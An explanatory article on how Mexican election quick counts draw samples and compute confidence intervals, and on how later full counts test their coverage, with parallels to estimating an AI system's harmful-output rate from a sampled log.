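# Testing sample-based estimates of harmful AI output against a later full count: what election quick counts show

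## What a quick count and a sampled harm rate each estimate

A quick count estimates an election result on election night from a random sample of polling stations. Officials at each station count the ballots as usual. Observers or election staff then copy the totals at the sampled stations and send them to a central team, which projects the overall result. The method is also called parallel vote tabulation and, more recently, process and results verification for transparency.

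*Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a guide for election observers, traces the quick count to the Philippines in 1986, when a citizens' movement called NAMFREL organised 500,000 people to gather results from every polling station in the country. Their tally covered most stations and showed Corazon Aquino ahead, while the election commission tried to declare Ferdinand Marcos the winner with 53.6% of the vote. Two years later, in the plebiscite on Augusto Pinochet's rule, a Chilean group took a statistical sample instead of collecting results from all 22,000 polling stations, and correctly forecast the "No" side's victory. Citizen groups have since run quick counts in about 170 elections in more than 50 countries.

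Non-partisan observer groups still run most quick counts, according to *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), an explainer from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body. Media companies, parties and electoral authorities rarely do. Observers usually aim to deter or detect fraud, or to give the public a credible figure when official results are slow. In Georgia in 2003, a quick count showed that the opposition had won an election that the authorities had awarded to the ruling party. In Bulgaria in 1990, a quick count persuaded an angry opposition rally that its side had lost fairly.

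In all these cases the observers used the sample to check the official count. Where people have good reason to trust the full count (the later tally of every polling station), they can also use it to check the sample and its margins of error.

Mexico is unusually well suited to that check because the National Electoral Institute (INE) runs its own quick counts and later publishes the full results beside them. For the elections of 2 June 2024, it appointed a committee of eleven technical advisers, who ran twelve quick counts covering the presidency, both chambers of Congress, eight governorships and the head of government of Mexico City. According to INE's *Descripción general de los Conteos Rápidos*, the committee chose the polling stations at random in a public session two days before the vote. On election night, INE staff copied the results at the chosen stations, operators entered the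 figures, and the committee used them to produce estimates that INE announced within hours.

### Polls and running tallies

Opinion pollsters ask people how they intend to vote, and exit pollsters ask voters leaving the polling station how they have just voted. Both methods depend on voters' answers, and some voters decline to answer or answer dishonestly. The ACE Project, an online reference on elections, describes a quick count as a partial count of actual results, so it involves no questions to voters. The unit of analysis also differs. It is the polling station in a quick count and mainly the individual voter in an exit poll, according to *Conteos rápidos y encuestas de salida en las elecciones mexicanas* (Carrera Barroso, 2019).

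A quick count is better than an exit poll for testing a margin of error. When an exit poll misses the result, the cause may be sampling error or voters' reluctance to say how they voted, and you can't tell which from the final tally. A quick count doesn't rely on voters' answers, so its error comes mostly from sampling, along with stations that fail to report and clerical slips.

The running preliminary tally is easier to confuse with a quick count, since both use the same paperwork on the same night. Mexico's version, the PREP (its Spanish initials), aims to publish every polling station's tally sheet as it arrives. UC San Diego's *Democratic Integrity* (2024), a newsletter on the Mexican election, calls it a census of the tally sheets and warns that urban stations often appear before remote ones. So the early figures come from a large but unrepresentative part of the country. The PREP also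 closes after 24 hours, with some sheets still missing.

Only the district count is legally binding. In each of the 300 federal districts, officials add up the tally sheets from all polling stations and recount the ballots where the law requires it. The presidential count finished on the afternoon of 6 June, after the district councils had recounted 68% of the ballot packages, according to INE's *Informe que presenta la Secretaría Ejecutiva, sobre la realización de cómputos distritales* (2024). INE's *Resultados Cómputos 2024* (2025) records a final total of 60,115,184 votes, whereas the PREP had stopped at about 56.1 million.

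A gap of that size can change whether an estimate is judged correct. In the race for governor of Jalisco, the quick count estimated that the winner, Pablo Lemus, had between 42.5% and 45.1% of the vote. His share was outside that range in the preliminary tally, at 41.89%, but inside it in the completed district count, at 43.17%. The winner's share in Chiapas also fell outside the quick count's range in the preliminary tally and inside it in the full count. Anyone who had checked these two quick counts against the preliminary tally would have wrongly recorded both as failures.

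### Interval, stated confidence and coverage

The range given for Lemus is an interval, meaning a lower and an upper limit for the quantity the sample estimates, and each candidate gets a separate one. For the presidency, the committee announced intervals of 58.3% to 60.7% for Claudia Sheinbaum, 26.6% to 28.6% for Xóchitl Gálvez and 9.9% to 10.8% for Jorge Álvarez Máynez. The final figures from the district count were 59.76%, 27.45% and 10.32%, all within their intervals.

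Wide intervals can also prevent a quick count from identifying a winner. In Yucatán, the intervals for the two leading candidates for governor were 46.5% to 51.6% and 41.4% to 46.7%. These overlap by 0.2 percentage points, so the quick count could not show who had won, although the district count later put the candidates more than nine points apart. Both intervals contained the candidate's final share.

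The width of an interval depends partly on its stated confidence, which is the share of intervals the method is supposed to get right. INE's rules require 95%, which is also the convention among observer groups. This percentage describes the method, because any single published interval either contains the result of the full count or does not. If the committee drew many fresh samples of polling stations and computed an interval from each, about 19 in 20 of those intervals should contain that result.

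With the usual bell-shaped sampling error, the true value falls in the middle half of a 95% interval in about two samples out of three. Brothers and colleagues make a common mistake when they add that every point in the range is equally likely.

Coverage is the share of a method's intervals that contain the true value. Stated confidence is the coverage claimed in advance. A method with a stated confidence of 95% and a coverage of 80% misses the true value 20% of the time, four times as often as its users would expect.

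A single miss is weak evidence that a method is unsound. A sound 95% method misses the true value 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one miss in 20 independent intervals is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a method is ten times as likely to have its promised 95% coverage as to have only 80% coverage. A miss has a 5% probability if coverage is 95% and a 20% probability if it is 80%, so after one miss the analyst should still favour 95% coverage by 2.5 to 1. A single hit is even weaker evidence, because both methods produce hits most of the time.

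The size of a miss helps indicate its cause. If the full count lands just outside the interval, chance is a good explanation. If it lands twice as far from the centre as the interval's edge, a fault in the sample, the data or the formula becomes much more likely, because chance alone would produce a miss that large in only about one sample in 11,000 (again assuming bell-shaped error).

Judging coverage therefore requires many intervals. INE's *Informe Final de Actividades* (2024) compares the committee's estimates with completed counts for eleven of its twelve races, and with only the preliminary tally for Puebla. The eleven races give 44 intervals for candidates and parties, all of which contain the final figure, so observed coverage was 100% against a stated 95%. This result is good but not decisive, because if the 44 intervals were independent and true coverage were exactly 95%, all of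 them would still contain the final figure about one time in ten. The intervals are also not independent, since all the candidates in a race share one sample. Intervals that were wider than necessary could also produce a perfect record.

The UC San Diego newsletter reports 49 official quick counts in Mexico between 1994 and the 2024 election, and describes all of them as accurate and in agreement with the final results. This is weak evidence about coverage, because a quick count can name the right winner even when one or more of its intervals miss the final figures.

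### The same procedure on an AI system's log

A company that operates an AI system, such as a chatbot, can log the system's outputs and write a definition of which ones are harmful. The definition might cover outputs that give usable instructions for making a weapon or encourage a user to self-harm. The harmful-output rate is the share of all outputs in a given period that meet the definition.

Reading every output takes time and money, so the developer draws a random sample from the log and has a judge, either a person or another AI model, label each sampled output as harmful or not. The developer then reports the sample's harm rate with an interval. Later it has the whole log labelled, which corresponds to the full count in an election. The developer can then check whether the earlier interval contained the rate in the whole log.

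The parts of the two procedures correspond as follows.

| | Election | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in the sample | Polling station | Logged output |
| Sampling frame (the list from which the sample comes) | All polling stations | All outputs logged in the period |
| Record for each unit | Tally sheet | Label: harmful or not |
| Who makes the record | Polling station officials | Judge |
| Quantity estimated | Candidate's share of the vote | Harmful-output rate |
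| Early estimate | Quick count | Rate in the labelled sample |
| Full count | District count | Exhaustive review |

The units in the first row differ in scale. A Mexican polling station in 2024 held about 350 presidential votes on average, and the sample includes either all of a station's votes or none, whereas each logged output has a single label. If the developer samples whole conversations, each with many outputs, the conversation is the closer match to the polling station, and the interval calculation has to account for this grouping.

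A quick count and a sampled harm rate each estimate only what the full count will show. A quick count projects the sum of the tally sheets, whether or not the election was fair. In 2013, Zimbabwean observers judged the conditions before the vote so poor that no result could reflect what voters wanted. They still sent people to a sample of polling stations to report on the conduct of the voting, but decided not to publish a projection of the result. Similarly, a sampled harmful-output rate applies only to one log, one period and one definition of harm. An excellent estimate for October can be a poor guide to November, when users may ask for different things or the developer may have changed the model.

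Developers also try to forecast later rates, which is a separate task. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has it write new responses to recent real conversations and uses them to estimate how often undesired behaviour will occur in use. It can repeat the measurement on real traffic after release. Such a forecast can be wrong because the traffic has changed in the meantime. Comparing a sample with a full review of the same log avoids this problem, so it is a cleaner test of the interval itself.

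Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the true harmful-output rate is 0.1%. The developer, who does not yet know this rate, draws 10,000 outputs at random and has them labelled. On average, such a sample contains 10 harmful outputs, which would give the correct estimate of 0.1%. Another sample might contain 6 or 15, which would give an estimate of 0.06% or 0.15%. Because the developer sees only one sample, it has to use that sample to compute an interval that allows for this variation. Finding the true count of 1,000 requires an exhaustive review, which takes a hundred times as many labels.

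This example differs from an election in two ways. First, harmful outputs are rare. A leading candidate's votes make up a large part of any sample, whereas the developer's estimate rests on about ten harmful outputs among 10,000. Second, the full count may be less reliable. District officials who doubt a tally sheet can open the package and recount the paper ballots in front of the parties' representatives, while an exhaustive review consists of a million separate judgements, some of which may be wrong.

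## How a quick count draws its sample and computes its intervals

For the 2024 presidential quick count, INE's committee used a stratified sample. It grouped the country's polling stations into 300 strata, one for each federal electoral district, and drew a separate sample from each. Within a district, it used simple random sampling without replacement, meaning every station had the same chance of selection and none could be picked twice. The committee's plan, *Criterios científicos, logísticos y operativos para la realización de los Conteos Rápidos* (2024), set the sample at 7,500 of roughly 170,000 stations.

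INE's rules require the widest possible geographic spread, which stratifying by district guarantees. Stratifying also makes the estimate more precise. A simple random sample of the whole country could, by chance, contain too many stations from districts where one candidate is strong. Fixing each district's share of the sample in advance prevents this, so the only remaining sampling error comes from differences between stations in the same district. The gain is greatest when stations within a district vote alike and the districts differ from one another. In 2006 and 2012 the committees also split districts into urban and non-urban parts, but simulations for 2018 showed little further benefit and the committee dropped the split.

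Each district's share of the sample was proportional to its number of stations. A district with 600 of the 170,000 stations would get 7,500 × 600 / 170,000 = 26.47 stations before rounding. The committee rounded these figures down, then gave one of the leftover stations each to the districts with the largest fractional parts. An average district had about 567 stations and contributed 25.

The committee then made two adjustments for election night. It enlarged the samples in Sinaloa and Baja California Sur by 39.0% and 27.3%, bringing the total to 7,602, because those states are an hour behind the centre of the country and their results arrive late. It also had to keep the twelve quick counts from overloading the same field staff, since separate draws could have put one station in as many as four samples. It drew the Senate sample first, then the Chamber of Deputies sample from the remaining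 stations, and then the presidential and state samples from the stations still left. Because the stations already taken had been chosen at random, all stations in a district still had an equal chance of entering the presidential sample.

### Setting the sample size from past elections

The length of an interval depends on how much the stations within a district differ, and nobody knows that before the vote. The committee used the presidential elections of 2012 and 2018 as stand-ins, because it had complete results for every station in both. Manuel Mendoza, one of its statisticians, tried sample sizes from 6,000 to 8,000 in steps of 500. For each size and each election, the procedure was:

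1. Draw a stratified sample from the old results.
2. Estimate the four candidates' shares from that sample, with a 95% interval for each.
3. Record the largest of the four errors and the longest of the four intervals.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, keeping track of how often the intervals contain the known result.

With 7,500 stations, the longest interval was under 0.4 percentage points in nearly all the 2012 samples, but over 0.45 in most of the 2018 samples. The committee's planning figure, a maximum length of 0.47 points at 95% confidence, comes from the 2018 results. Coverage was close to 95% for both elections, though more variable for 2018.

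A larger sample would have shortened the intervals only slightly. Interval length is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so going from 6,000 stations to 8,000 shortens an interval by 13%. A separate simulation fits this rule. Erdely (2019), in *A copula based approach for electoral quick counts*, drew 10,000 samples of 5,254 stations, the number that reported in time in 2018, and found an average length of 0.55 points for the winner with the same estimation method. Multiplying by √(5,254/7,500) gives 0.46, almost exactly the committee's figure.

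Mendoza concluded that fewer than 7,500 stations might have been enough. He recommended 7,500 anyway because the simulations unrealistically assumed that every selected station would report and that the committee would use a single method. In 2018 only 67.5% of the sample had arrived when the committee made its final estimate, and in 2024 the committee merged the intervals of three teams. The 0.47 points are therefore a best case. The interval INE announced for Claudia Sheinbaum was 2.4 points wide.

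### The public draw

The calculations assume that nobody steers the selection of stations or treats the selected stations differently afterwards. INE held the draw in a public session in its auditorium, in front of party representatives and a notary, and broadcast it live. INE's *Informe Final de Actividades desempeñadas y de los resultados obtenidos* (2024) describes the procedure.

A computer program makes its random choices from a starting number called a seed. The same program, station list and seed always produce the same sample, so anyone who could choose the seed could try thousands in private and keep one that gave a convenient sample. INE built the seed from three six-digit numbers, each written down and entered by a different volunteer from the audience. A cheat would have needed all three volunteers to know the seed beforehand. Three more volunteers then typed the numbers in again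 to guard against typing errors, which would have left INE with a written seed that did not reproduce the sample.

An unpredictable seed doesn't protect the draw if someone can change the program or the station list. The committee delivered both with integrity codes, short strings computed from a file's contents that change if even one character of the file changes. INE staff recomputed the codes on a new computer and the official witnesses confirmed that they matched, which ruled out a late substitution. The check can't reveal a fault that was in the program from the start, because the code would still match. After the draw, INE computed a code for the samples themselves and gave the witnesses a printed copy, so that nobody could later swap in a different list unnoticed.

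The sample is also kept secret, because a party that knew which stations were in it could concentrate pressure or fraud on them, and the sample would no longer resemble the rest of the country. INE encrypted the lists with a three-part password. Two committee members and the committee's technical secretary each entered one part of seven characters, so no single insider could open the lists. One encrypted USB stick went to the technical secretary, whose staff sent each district office the list of its own sampled stations. A second stick went into a sealed envelope with the integrity codes and the handwritten seed numbers, and the computer went into a separate envelope. INE locked both envelopes in a vault so that an auditor could rerun the draw.

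According to Vocero (2024), a Mexican news site, the electoral councillor Carla Humphrey responded to speculation on social media by saying that nobody knew the complete selection. But district offices needed to know their own part to prepare, so secrecy at the local level depended on INE's staff.

### The ratio estimator

On election night, field staff copied the figures from the worksheet that officials use while counting, because it is ready sooner than the signed tally sheet. For each station that reported, the committee then had the candidate's votes and the total votes cast. One of the ways it turned these into a national percentage was the combined ratio estimator:

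R̂ = Σ Nₕȳₕ / Σ Nₕx̄ₕ

- R̂ is the estimate of the candidate's share of the vote.
- h labels the district, and Σ means a sum over all districts.
- Nₕ is the number of stations in district h.
- ȳₕ is the candidate's average number of votes per sampled station in district h.
- x̄ₕ is the average number of votes cast per sampled station in district h.

Multiplying a district's average per station by its number of stations estimates the district's total. The top of the fraction is therefore the candidate's estimated national vote, and the bottom is the estimated national turnout, which is also unknown on election night.

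Here is an invented country with two districts:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Stations in the district | 16 | 8 |
| Stations in the sample | 4 | 4 |
| Votes cast at each | 300, 400, 350, 350 | 200, 300, 250, 250 |
| Candidate's votes at each | 180, 220, 190, 210 | 60, 90, 80, 70 |

The candidate averages 200 votes per station in North and 75 in South, so the candidate's estimated total is 16 × 200 + 8 × 75 = 3,800. Votes cast average 350 per station in North and 250 in South, so the estimated total cast is 16 × 350 + 8 × 250 = 7,600. The candidate's estimated share is 3,800 / 7,600 = 50%.

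Adding up the raw sample instead would give 1,100 / 2,400 = 45.8%. That figure is too low because the sample covers half of South's stations but only a quarter of North's, and the candidate is weak in South. If the formula left out Nₕ, the extra stations in Sinaloa and Baja California Sur would distort the Mexican estimate in the same way, though far less.

To get an interval, the committee's classical method first estimates the variance of R̂, which measures how much it would change from one sample to another:

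V = (1/X̂²) × Σ Nₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) sₕ²/nₕ

X̂ is the estimated total of votes cast (7,600 in the example) and nₕ is the number of sampled stations in district h. The factor 1 − nₕ/Nₕ, called the finite population correction, shrinks the variance as the sample covers more of the district and reaches zero when every station is sampled. In Mexico it lowers the variance by only about 4%.

The term sₕ² measures how much the candidate's votes vary among a district's stations after adjusting for the number of votes cast at each. Each station's difference is the amount by which its votes for the candidate exceed the district average, minus R̂ times the amount by which its total votes cast exceed their district average. The sum of the squared differences, divided by nₕ − 1, gives sₕ². Because of the adjustment, a station that has more votes for the candidate only because more people voted there adds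 little to the variance.

In North the four differences are 5, −5, −10 and 10, and in South they are 10, −10, 5 and −5. Both sets give s² = 250/3, or 83.3. The sum in the formula is then 16² × 0.75 × 83.3/4 + 8² × 0.5 × 83.3/4, or about 4,667. Dividing by 7,600² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.90 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 48.2% to 51.8%. (With eight stations, 1.96 is really too small a multiplier, but it is fine for thousands.)

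A simple random sample of eight stations from the whole country would give a much wider interval, because the number of North stations in the sample would vary by chance. If the remaining stations resemble those in the table, the interval would extend more than six points either side of the estimate.

### Why the sample consists of whole stations

A quick count samples polling stations because voting is secret and, as NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* explains, the station is the smallest unit for which anyone publishes a count. (The National Democratic Institute, or NDI, is an American organisation that supports election observers.) A random sample of individual ballots would be more efficient. People who vote at the same station are neighbours and tend to have similar politics, so after the first hundred ballots from a station, the next hundred add little information about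 the country.

Statisticians express the loss of precision from sampling votes by station as a design effect, the ratio of the variance to that of a simple random sample of the same number of votes. With m votes per station, it is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two votes at the same station, so even a small ρ can increase the variance substantially when m is large.

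At about 350 votes each, the 7,500 stations in the Mexican plan hold roughly 2.6 million votes. If these were independently chosen ballots, the 95% interval for a candidate near 50% would be about 0.12 points long. The committee's simulations gave 0.47 points, about four times as long, so the design effect was about 15. The 2.6 million votes therefore gave about as much precision as 175,000 independently chosen ones. This corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.04, after stratification has removed the differences between districts.

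The variance formula above accounts for clustering because it treats station totals, not individual votes, as observations. Other calculations do not account for it. For Peru's 2001 election, NDI calculated that a margin of error of 0.32 points at 99% confidence required a sample of 163,185 individual voters, then divided that number by 160 voters per station to get a sample of 1,020 stations. This assumes that voters at the same station are no more alike than voters picked at random from the whole country.

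NDI recognises the problem and puts the true margin somewhere between the figure for 163,185 voters and the figure for 1,020 stations. By NDI's own formula, the figure for stations is about four points, so the range is too wide to be much use. If the Mexican clustering figure of 0.04 also held for Peru, the real margin was about 0.9 points, nearly three times the planned one. Simulating from past station results, as the Mexican committee did, avoids this guesswork where such results exist.

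### The bootstrap for a stratified sample

The bootstrap uses a computer to calculate how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. It draws many new samples from the original one, which stands in for the country, recalculates the estimate for each, and measures the spread of the results. Because it needs no variance formula, it also works for quantities that lack a convenient one, such as the number of seats a party will win.

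The ordinary bootstrap draws n stations from the n in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw. For a stratified sample, the statistician does this separately in each district. The resulting variance is too small by a factor of (nₕ − 1)/nₕ, where nₕ is the number of stations sampled in district h. This matters when nₕ is small. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) suggests correcting it by drawing one station fewer in each district. A second error makes the variance too large, because the real draw did not put stations back. Chauvet (2025), in *A review of bootstrap methods for survey sampling*, notes that this error is small unless the sample includes a sizeable part of the population.

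For an average Mexican district, with 25 of 567 stations in the sample, the two errors almost cancel because the first lowers the variance by 4% and the second raises it by nearly 5%. This is a coincidence, and the errors stop cancelling when stations fail to report. If only five stations report, the first error lowers the variance by 20% and the second raises it by less than 1%.

The mirror-match bootstrap corrects both errors. It imitates the original draw on a smaller scale. Rodríguez, Nieto-Barajas and Pérez-Pérez (2022) describe it in *Dealing with missing data under stratified sampling designs*, where they apply it to Mexico's 2021 quick count for the Chamber of Deputies. Let fₕ = nₕ/Nₕ be the fraction of district h's stations in the sample.

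1. From the nₕ sampled stations, draw fₕ × nₕ without replacement.
2. Put them back and repeat until there have been 1/fₕ such draws, which together contain nₕ stations.
3. Do the same in every district and compute the national estimate from the stations drawn.
4. Repeat the whole process many times, sort the estimates, and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as the 95% interval.

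Each small draw takes the same fraction fₕ of the sample as the sample took of the district, so its mean has variance (1 − fₕ)sₕ²/(fₕnₕ), where sₕ² is now the variance between the sampled stations. Averaging 1/fₕ such draws gives (1 − fₕ)sₕ²/nₕ, the correct variance for sampling without replacement. When the numbers in steps 1 and 2 are not whole, the method rounds them at random in a way that keeps the estimates unbiased.

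In the invented country, fₕ is a quarter in North and a half in South. The computer therefore makes four separate draws of one station in North, and two separate draws of two different stations in South. Suppose it draws the first, third, fourth and fourth stations in North, and in South the first and third, then the first and fourth. The candidate's average is now 197.5 votes per station in North and 67.5 in South, and the average number of votes cast is 337.5 in North and 225 in South. The estimate becomes 3,700 / 7,200, or 51.4%. Over thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of these estimates should be close to the 0.90 points from the formula.

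### The Bayesian normal model

A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, called the prior, and updates it with the data. Mendoza and Luis Enrique Nieto-Barajas published such a method for Mexican quick counts in 2016, and the committee's sample-size simulations used it. As Erdely sets it out, the model describes the votes for one candidate at one station as

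X ~ Normal(mean ℓθ, variance ℓ/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of registered voters on the station's list, and θ is the share of registered voters in the district who vote for the candidate. A larger value of the parameter τ means the district's stations agree more closely. The model treats abstention as one more "candidate", so that everyone on the list is assigned to one.

The prior is deliberately vague, treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the update, θ has a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1 and centred on the candidate's votes at the sampled stations divided by the number of registered voters there. The distribution's width depends on how far individual stations depart from that centre, so the model accounts for clustering, as the variance formula does.

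The computer then draws a value of θ for every candidate in every district. It averages each candidate's values across districts, weighting by registered voters. Dividing that average by the sum of the averages for everyone except abstainers gives the candidate's share of the votes cast. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution for that share, and the middle 95% of it is the interval.

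Suppose each North station has 600 registered voters and each South station 500. The candidate's θ is centred on 800/2,400 = 33.3% in North and 300/2,000 = 15% in South. Weighting these by the districts' 9,600 and 4,000 registered voters gives 27.9% of the national list. Turnout is 55.9%, so the candidate's share of the votes cast is 27.9/55.9 = 50%, the same as the ratio estimator gives.

With its original prior, the model needs at least two stations from a district. Rodríguez and colleagues changed the prior for τ so that a district with only one reporting station can still contribute. The model also assumes that the votes for different candidates at a station are independent. Mendoza and Nieto-Barajas defended this by citing an earlier analysis that found the dependence too weak to matter.

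Given the data and the model, a Bayesian 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true share. The classical 95% describes the method, which would produce intervals containing the true share in 95% of repeated samples. INE's rules allow either kind, and a full count can be used to test the coverage of both.

The two approaches gave very different intervals for the close presidential election of 2006. *La falacia del empate técnico electoral* (2018) reproduces a comparison by Mendoza and Nieto-Barajas at 99% confidence:

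| Candidate | Final result | Bayesian interval | Classical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felipe Calderón | 35.91% | 35.73–36.38% | 36.04–36.19% |
| Andrés Manuel López Obrador | 35.29% | 35.05–35.62% | 35.27–35.39% |
| Roberto Madrazo | 22.19% | 21.72–22.22% | 21.91–22.01% |

All three Bayesian intervals contain the final result, but only one of the three classical intervals does. The classical intervals are less than a quarter as long, probably because their calculation ignores the clustering of votes within stations. The 7,263 stations that reported in 2006 held around 2.3 million votes. The formula for that many independent ballots gives Calderón a 99% interval 0.16 points long, close to the 0.15 points of the classical interval in the table.

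## How the full count tests the intervals: the State of Mexico election of 2017

The comparison of methods for 2006 rests on the one sample that the committee drew. Once officials have published the results of every polling station, a statistician can also draw thousands of other samples from them by computer and see how an interval method would have done on each. Erdely Ruiz (2019), in *Análisis estadístico ex post del conteo rápido institucional*, made both kinds of comparison for the 2017 election for governor of the State of Mexico. He also simulated the 10,000 samples from the 2018 presidential election, and he knew of no earlier method for reviewing a quick count in this way.

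He was also reviewing his own work, because he sat on the five-member committee that ran the count and he produced one of the three sets of estimates it merged. However, the station results are public and most of his calculations are easy to check, although one of his explanations is wrong.

### The sample and the nine intervals

The state's electoral institute, IEEM, held its first quick count for a governor's race on the night of 4 June 2017. The committee used the 45 local electoral districts as strata and drew a simple random sample of polling stations in each. It wanted a margin of error of at most 0.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, so no interval should be wider than one percentage point.

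To choose the sample size, the committee (COTECORA, its Spanish acronym) drew 50,000 samples at a time from the results of three past elections, trying six ways to stratify and sizes from 700 to 1,400 stations. Its *Informe Final sobre el Conteo Rápido de la Elección para Gobernador* (2017) gives the results. Stratifying by municipality gave smaller margins than stratifying by district. But 23 municipalities had fewer than 20 stations, and if no data arrived from one of these municipalities, the committee could not compute its estimate. Every local district, by contrast, had at least 302 stations. With districts as strata, a sample of 1,200 stations gave a margin of 0.50 points in the least favourable of the three elections.

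In 2015 only 66% of the sampled stations in the state had reported by 10.15 p.m., so the committee requested 1,818 (1,200 / 0.66) of the 18,605 stations. By 9.10 p.m. on election night it had figures from 1,347 of them, and it made its final estimate. Its members computed intervals in three ways (a Bayesian model, the classical formulas for ratio estimators, and the bootstrap) and merged the results. Alonso y Coria, Aparicio Castillo and colleagues (2017) reported nine intervals that night in *Informe de Resultados del Comité Técnico Asesor del Conteo Rápido*. The last column gives the official results as Erdely Ruiz lists them.

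| | 95% interval | Full count |
|---|---|---|
| Alfredo del Mazo | 32.75–33.59% | 33.69% |
| Delfina Gómez | 30.73–31.53% | 30.91% |
| Juan Zepeda | 17.60–18.28% | 17.89% |
| Josefina Vázquez Mota | 10.99–11.57% | 11.28% |
| Teresa Castell | 2.15–2.27% | 2.15% |
| Óscar González | 1.03–1.13% | 1.08% |
| Unregistered candidates | 0.08–0.11% | 0.11% |
| Null votes | 2.95–3.29% | 2.89% |
| Turnout | 53.31–54.15% | 53.74% |

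Two of the nine intervals do not contain the full-count result. The vote share of Del Mazo, the winner, was 0.10 percentage points above his interval, and the share of null votes was 0.06 points below theirs. The separate intervals from the three methods also miss both results, so neither the choice of method nor the merging explains the misses.

The published figures don't settle whether Castell's official share fell inside her interval, which had a rounded lower limit of 2.15%. COTECORA gives the share as 2.14%, which would make a third miss. INE's *Informe sobre los Conteos Rápidos para las elecciones de Gobernador* (2017) reports two misses, but its table omits null votes, so its two must be Del Mazo and Castell. According to IEEM's *Análisis Estadístico de los Resultados de la Elección de Gobernador*, she received 130,156 of 6,056,145 votes, or 2.149%, about fifty votes short of 2.15%.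 The limits from the three methods imply that her merged lower limit was about 2.148% before rounding, so her share was probably just inside the interval. This remains uncertain because the three methods' limits are also rounded.

### Redrawing the sample 100,000 times

Erdely Ruiz first checked whether the sample had been large enough. Before the vote, the committee could only infer this from past elections, but the full count allows a direct answer. For each candidate he took these steps:

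1. Draw 100,000 stratified samples of 1,200 stations from the full count.
2. Estimate the candidate's share from each sample with the combined ratio estimator.
3. Measure how far each estimate is from the official share.
4. Find the distance that 95% of the estimates stay within. This is the margin of error that the sample could achieve.

With 1,200 stations, the largest margin of error was Del Mazo's, at 0.47 points, so that sample was large enough for the planned 0.5. Repeating the procedure with 1,347 stations gave margins that mostly agree with those the committee had reported. Del Mazo's reported margin was 0.42 points but should have been 0.45, so his interval would have about 93% coverage instead of 95%. For null votes, the committee reported 0.17 points when 0.10 would have been enough.

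The null-vote interval was therefore 70% longer than necessary, yet it still missed the official result. Its centre was 3.12%, which is 0.23 points from the official 2.89%, or 2.3 times the achievable margin. If sampling error is bell-shaped, about one sample in 100,000 would be off by that much. Del Mazo's official share was 0.52 points from the centre of his interval, or 1.2 times the achievable margin, and about one sample in 40 would be off by that much. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the null-vote miss, though it is a reasonable one for a miss like Del Mazo's.

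### The chance of two or more misses

Erdely Ruiz did not use the sizes of the misses in this way. He asked how often nine sound intervals would produce two misses or more. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing and they are all independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(x misses) = C(9, x) × 0.05ˣ × 0.95⁹⁻ˣ

Here C(9, x) is the number of ways to choose x intervals out of nine. The chance of no misses is 0.95⁹, or 63.0%, the chance of exactly one is 29.9%, and the chance of two or more is 7.1%.

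The nine intervals are not independent, because the shares must add up to 100%, so an overestimate for one candidate means an underestimate for others. To allow for this, he drew another 100,000 samples of 1,347 stations from the full count. In each sample, he built an interval around each estimate using the achievable margin from the previous step, and counted how many of the nine intervals missed the full-count result. Two or more missed in 9% of the samples. Dependence made little difference here, though he notes that it would matter more with fewer candidates.

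Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis only when the probability of a result that extreme is below 5%. Here it was 9%, so he did not reject the hypothesis that the committee had calculated all nine intervals correctly. But he added that 9% was too close to the threshold to count as an endorsement.

This caution is justified, because nine intervals are far too few to detect a bad method reliably. Under the binomial formula, the result falls below the 5% threshold only if at least three intervals miss. A method with only 80% coverage would miss that often in 26% of elections and pass the test in the rest.

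Two misses are still some evidence against the stated confidence. The probability of exactly two misses is 6.3% if coverage is 95% and 30.2% if it is 80%. An analyst who started at ten to one in favour of 95% coverage over 80% should now be at about two to one.

The test's result also depends on Castell's fifty votes. If her interval counts as a miss, there are three misses, and the binomial chance of three or more is 0.8%, so the test would reject the intervals. Counting hits and misses treats a miss by a thousandth of a point like one by a whole point, which makes the test unreliable when a result falls on a limit. It also obscures the strongest evidence in this election, which is that the miss on null votes alone was larger than sampling error could plausibly explain.

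### The figures that came in by telephone

A quick count can be wrong because of sampling error or because it has the wrong figures for the stations in its sample. In 2017, field staff copied the numbers from each tally sheet onto a form and read them over the telephone to IEEM's call centre, where an operator typed them in. An error could occur at any of these three steps.

To find these errors, Erdely Ruiz subtracted the official figures for the 1,347 stations in the sample from the figures the committee had received. He attributes all the differences to data capture, but some may come from later corrections. COTECORA notes that officials can correct illegible or missing figures on a tally sheet during the district count.

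Harmless slips should push a candidate's total up about as often as down. He tested this by keeping the size of every difference and assigning it a plus or minus sign at random. Repeating this many times shows how far from zero the average difference can get by chance. If three stations had errors of +5, +3 and +1, for example, two of the eight ways to assign the signs (all plus and all minus) would give a total as far from zero as the real one, so the probability of getting such a total by chance would be 25%.

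| | Stations with no difference | Average difference (votes per station) | Probability if signs are random | Interval from official figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Mazo | 84.1% | −0.19 | 51% | 32.96–33.80% |
| Gómez | 92.6% | +0.82 | under 1% | 30.65–31.45% |
| Zepeda | 92.9% | +0.04 | 79% | 17.67–18.35% |
| Vázquez Mota | 95.0% | +0.20 | 4% | 10.98–11.56% |
| Castell | 95.6% | +0.06 | 6% | 2.14–2.26% |
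| González | 96.9% | −0.05 | 9% | 1.05–1.15% |
| Unregistered | 96.2% | −0.06 | 3% | 0.10–0.13% |
| Null votes | 86.8% | +0.82 | under 1% | 2.74–3.08% |

Using a threshold of 1%, he concluded that chance could not easily explain the extra votes for Gómez or the extra null votes. Errors helped Gómez at 3.9% of stations and hurt her at 3.5%, so the imbalance comes from the size of the errors. An average of 0.82 extra votes per station adds up to about 1,100 votes over 1,347 stations. Only about 53 stations had errors in her favour, so those errors must have averaged at least 21 votes each.

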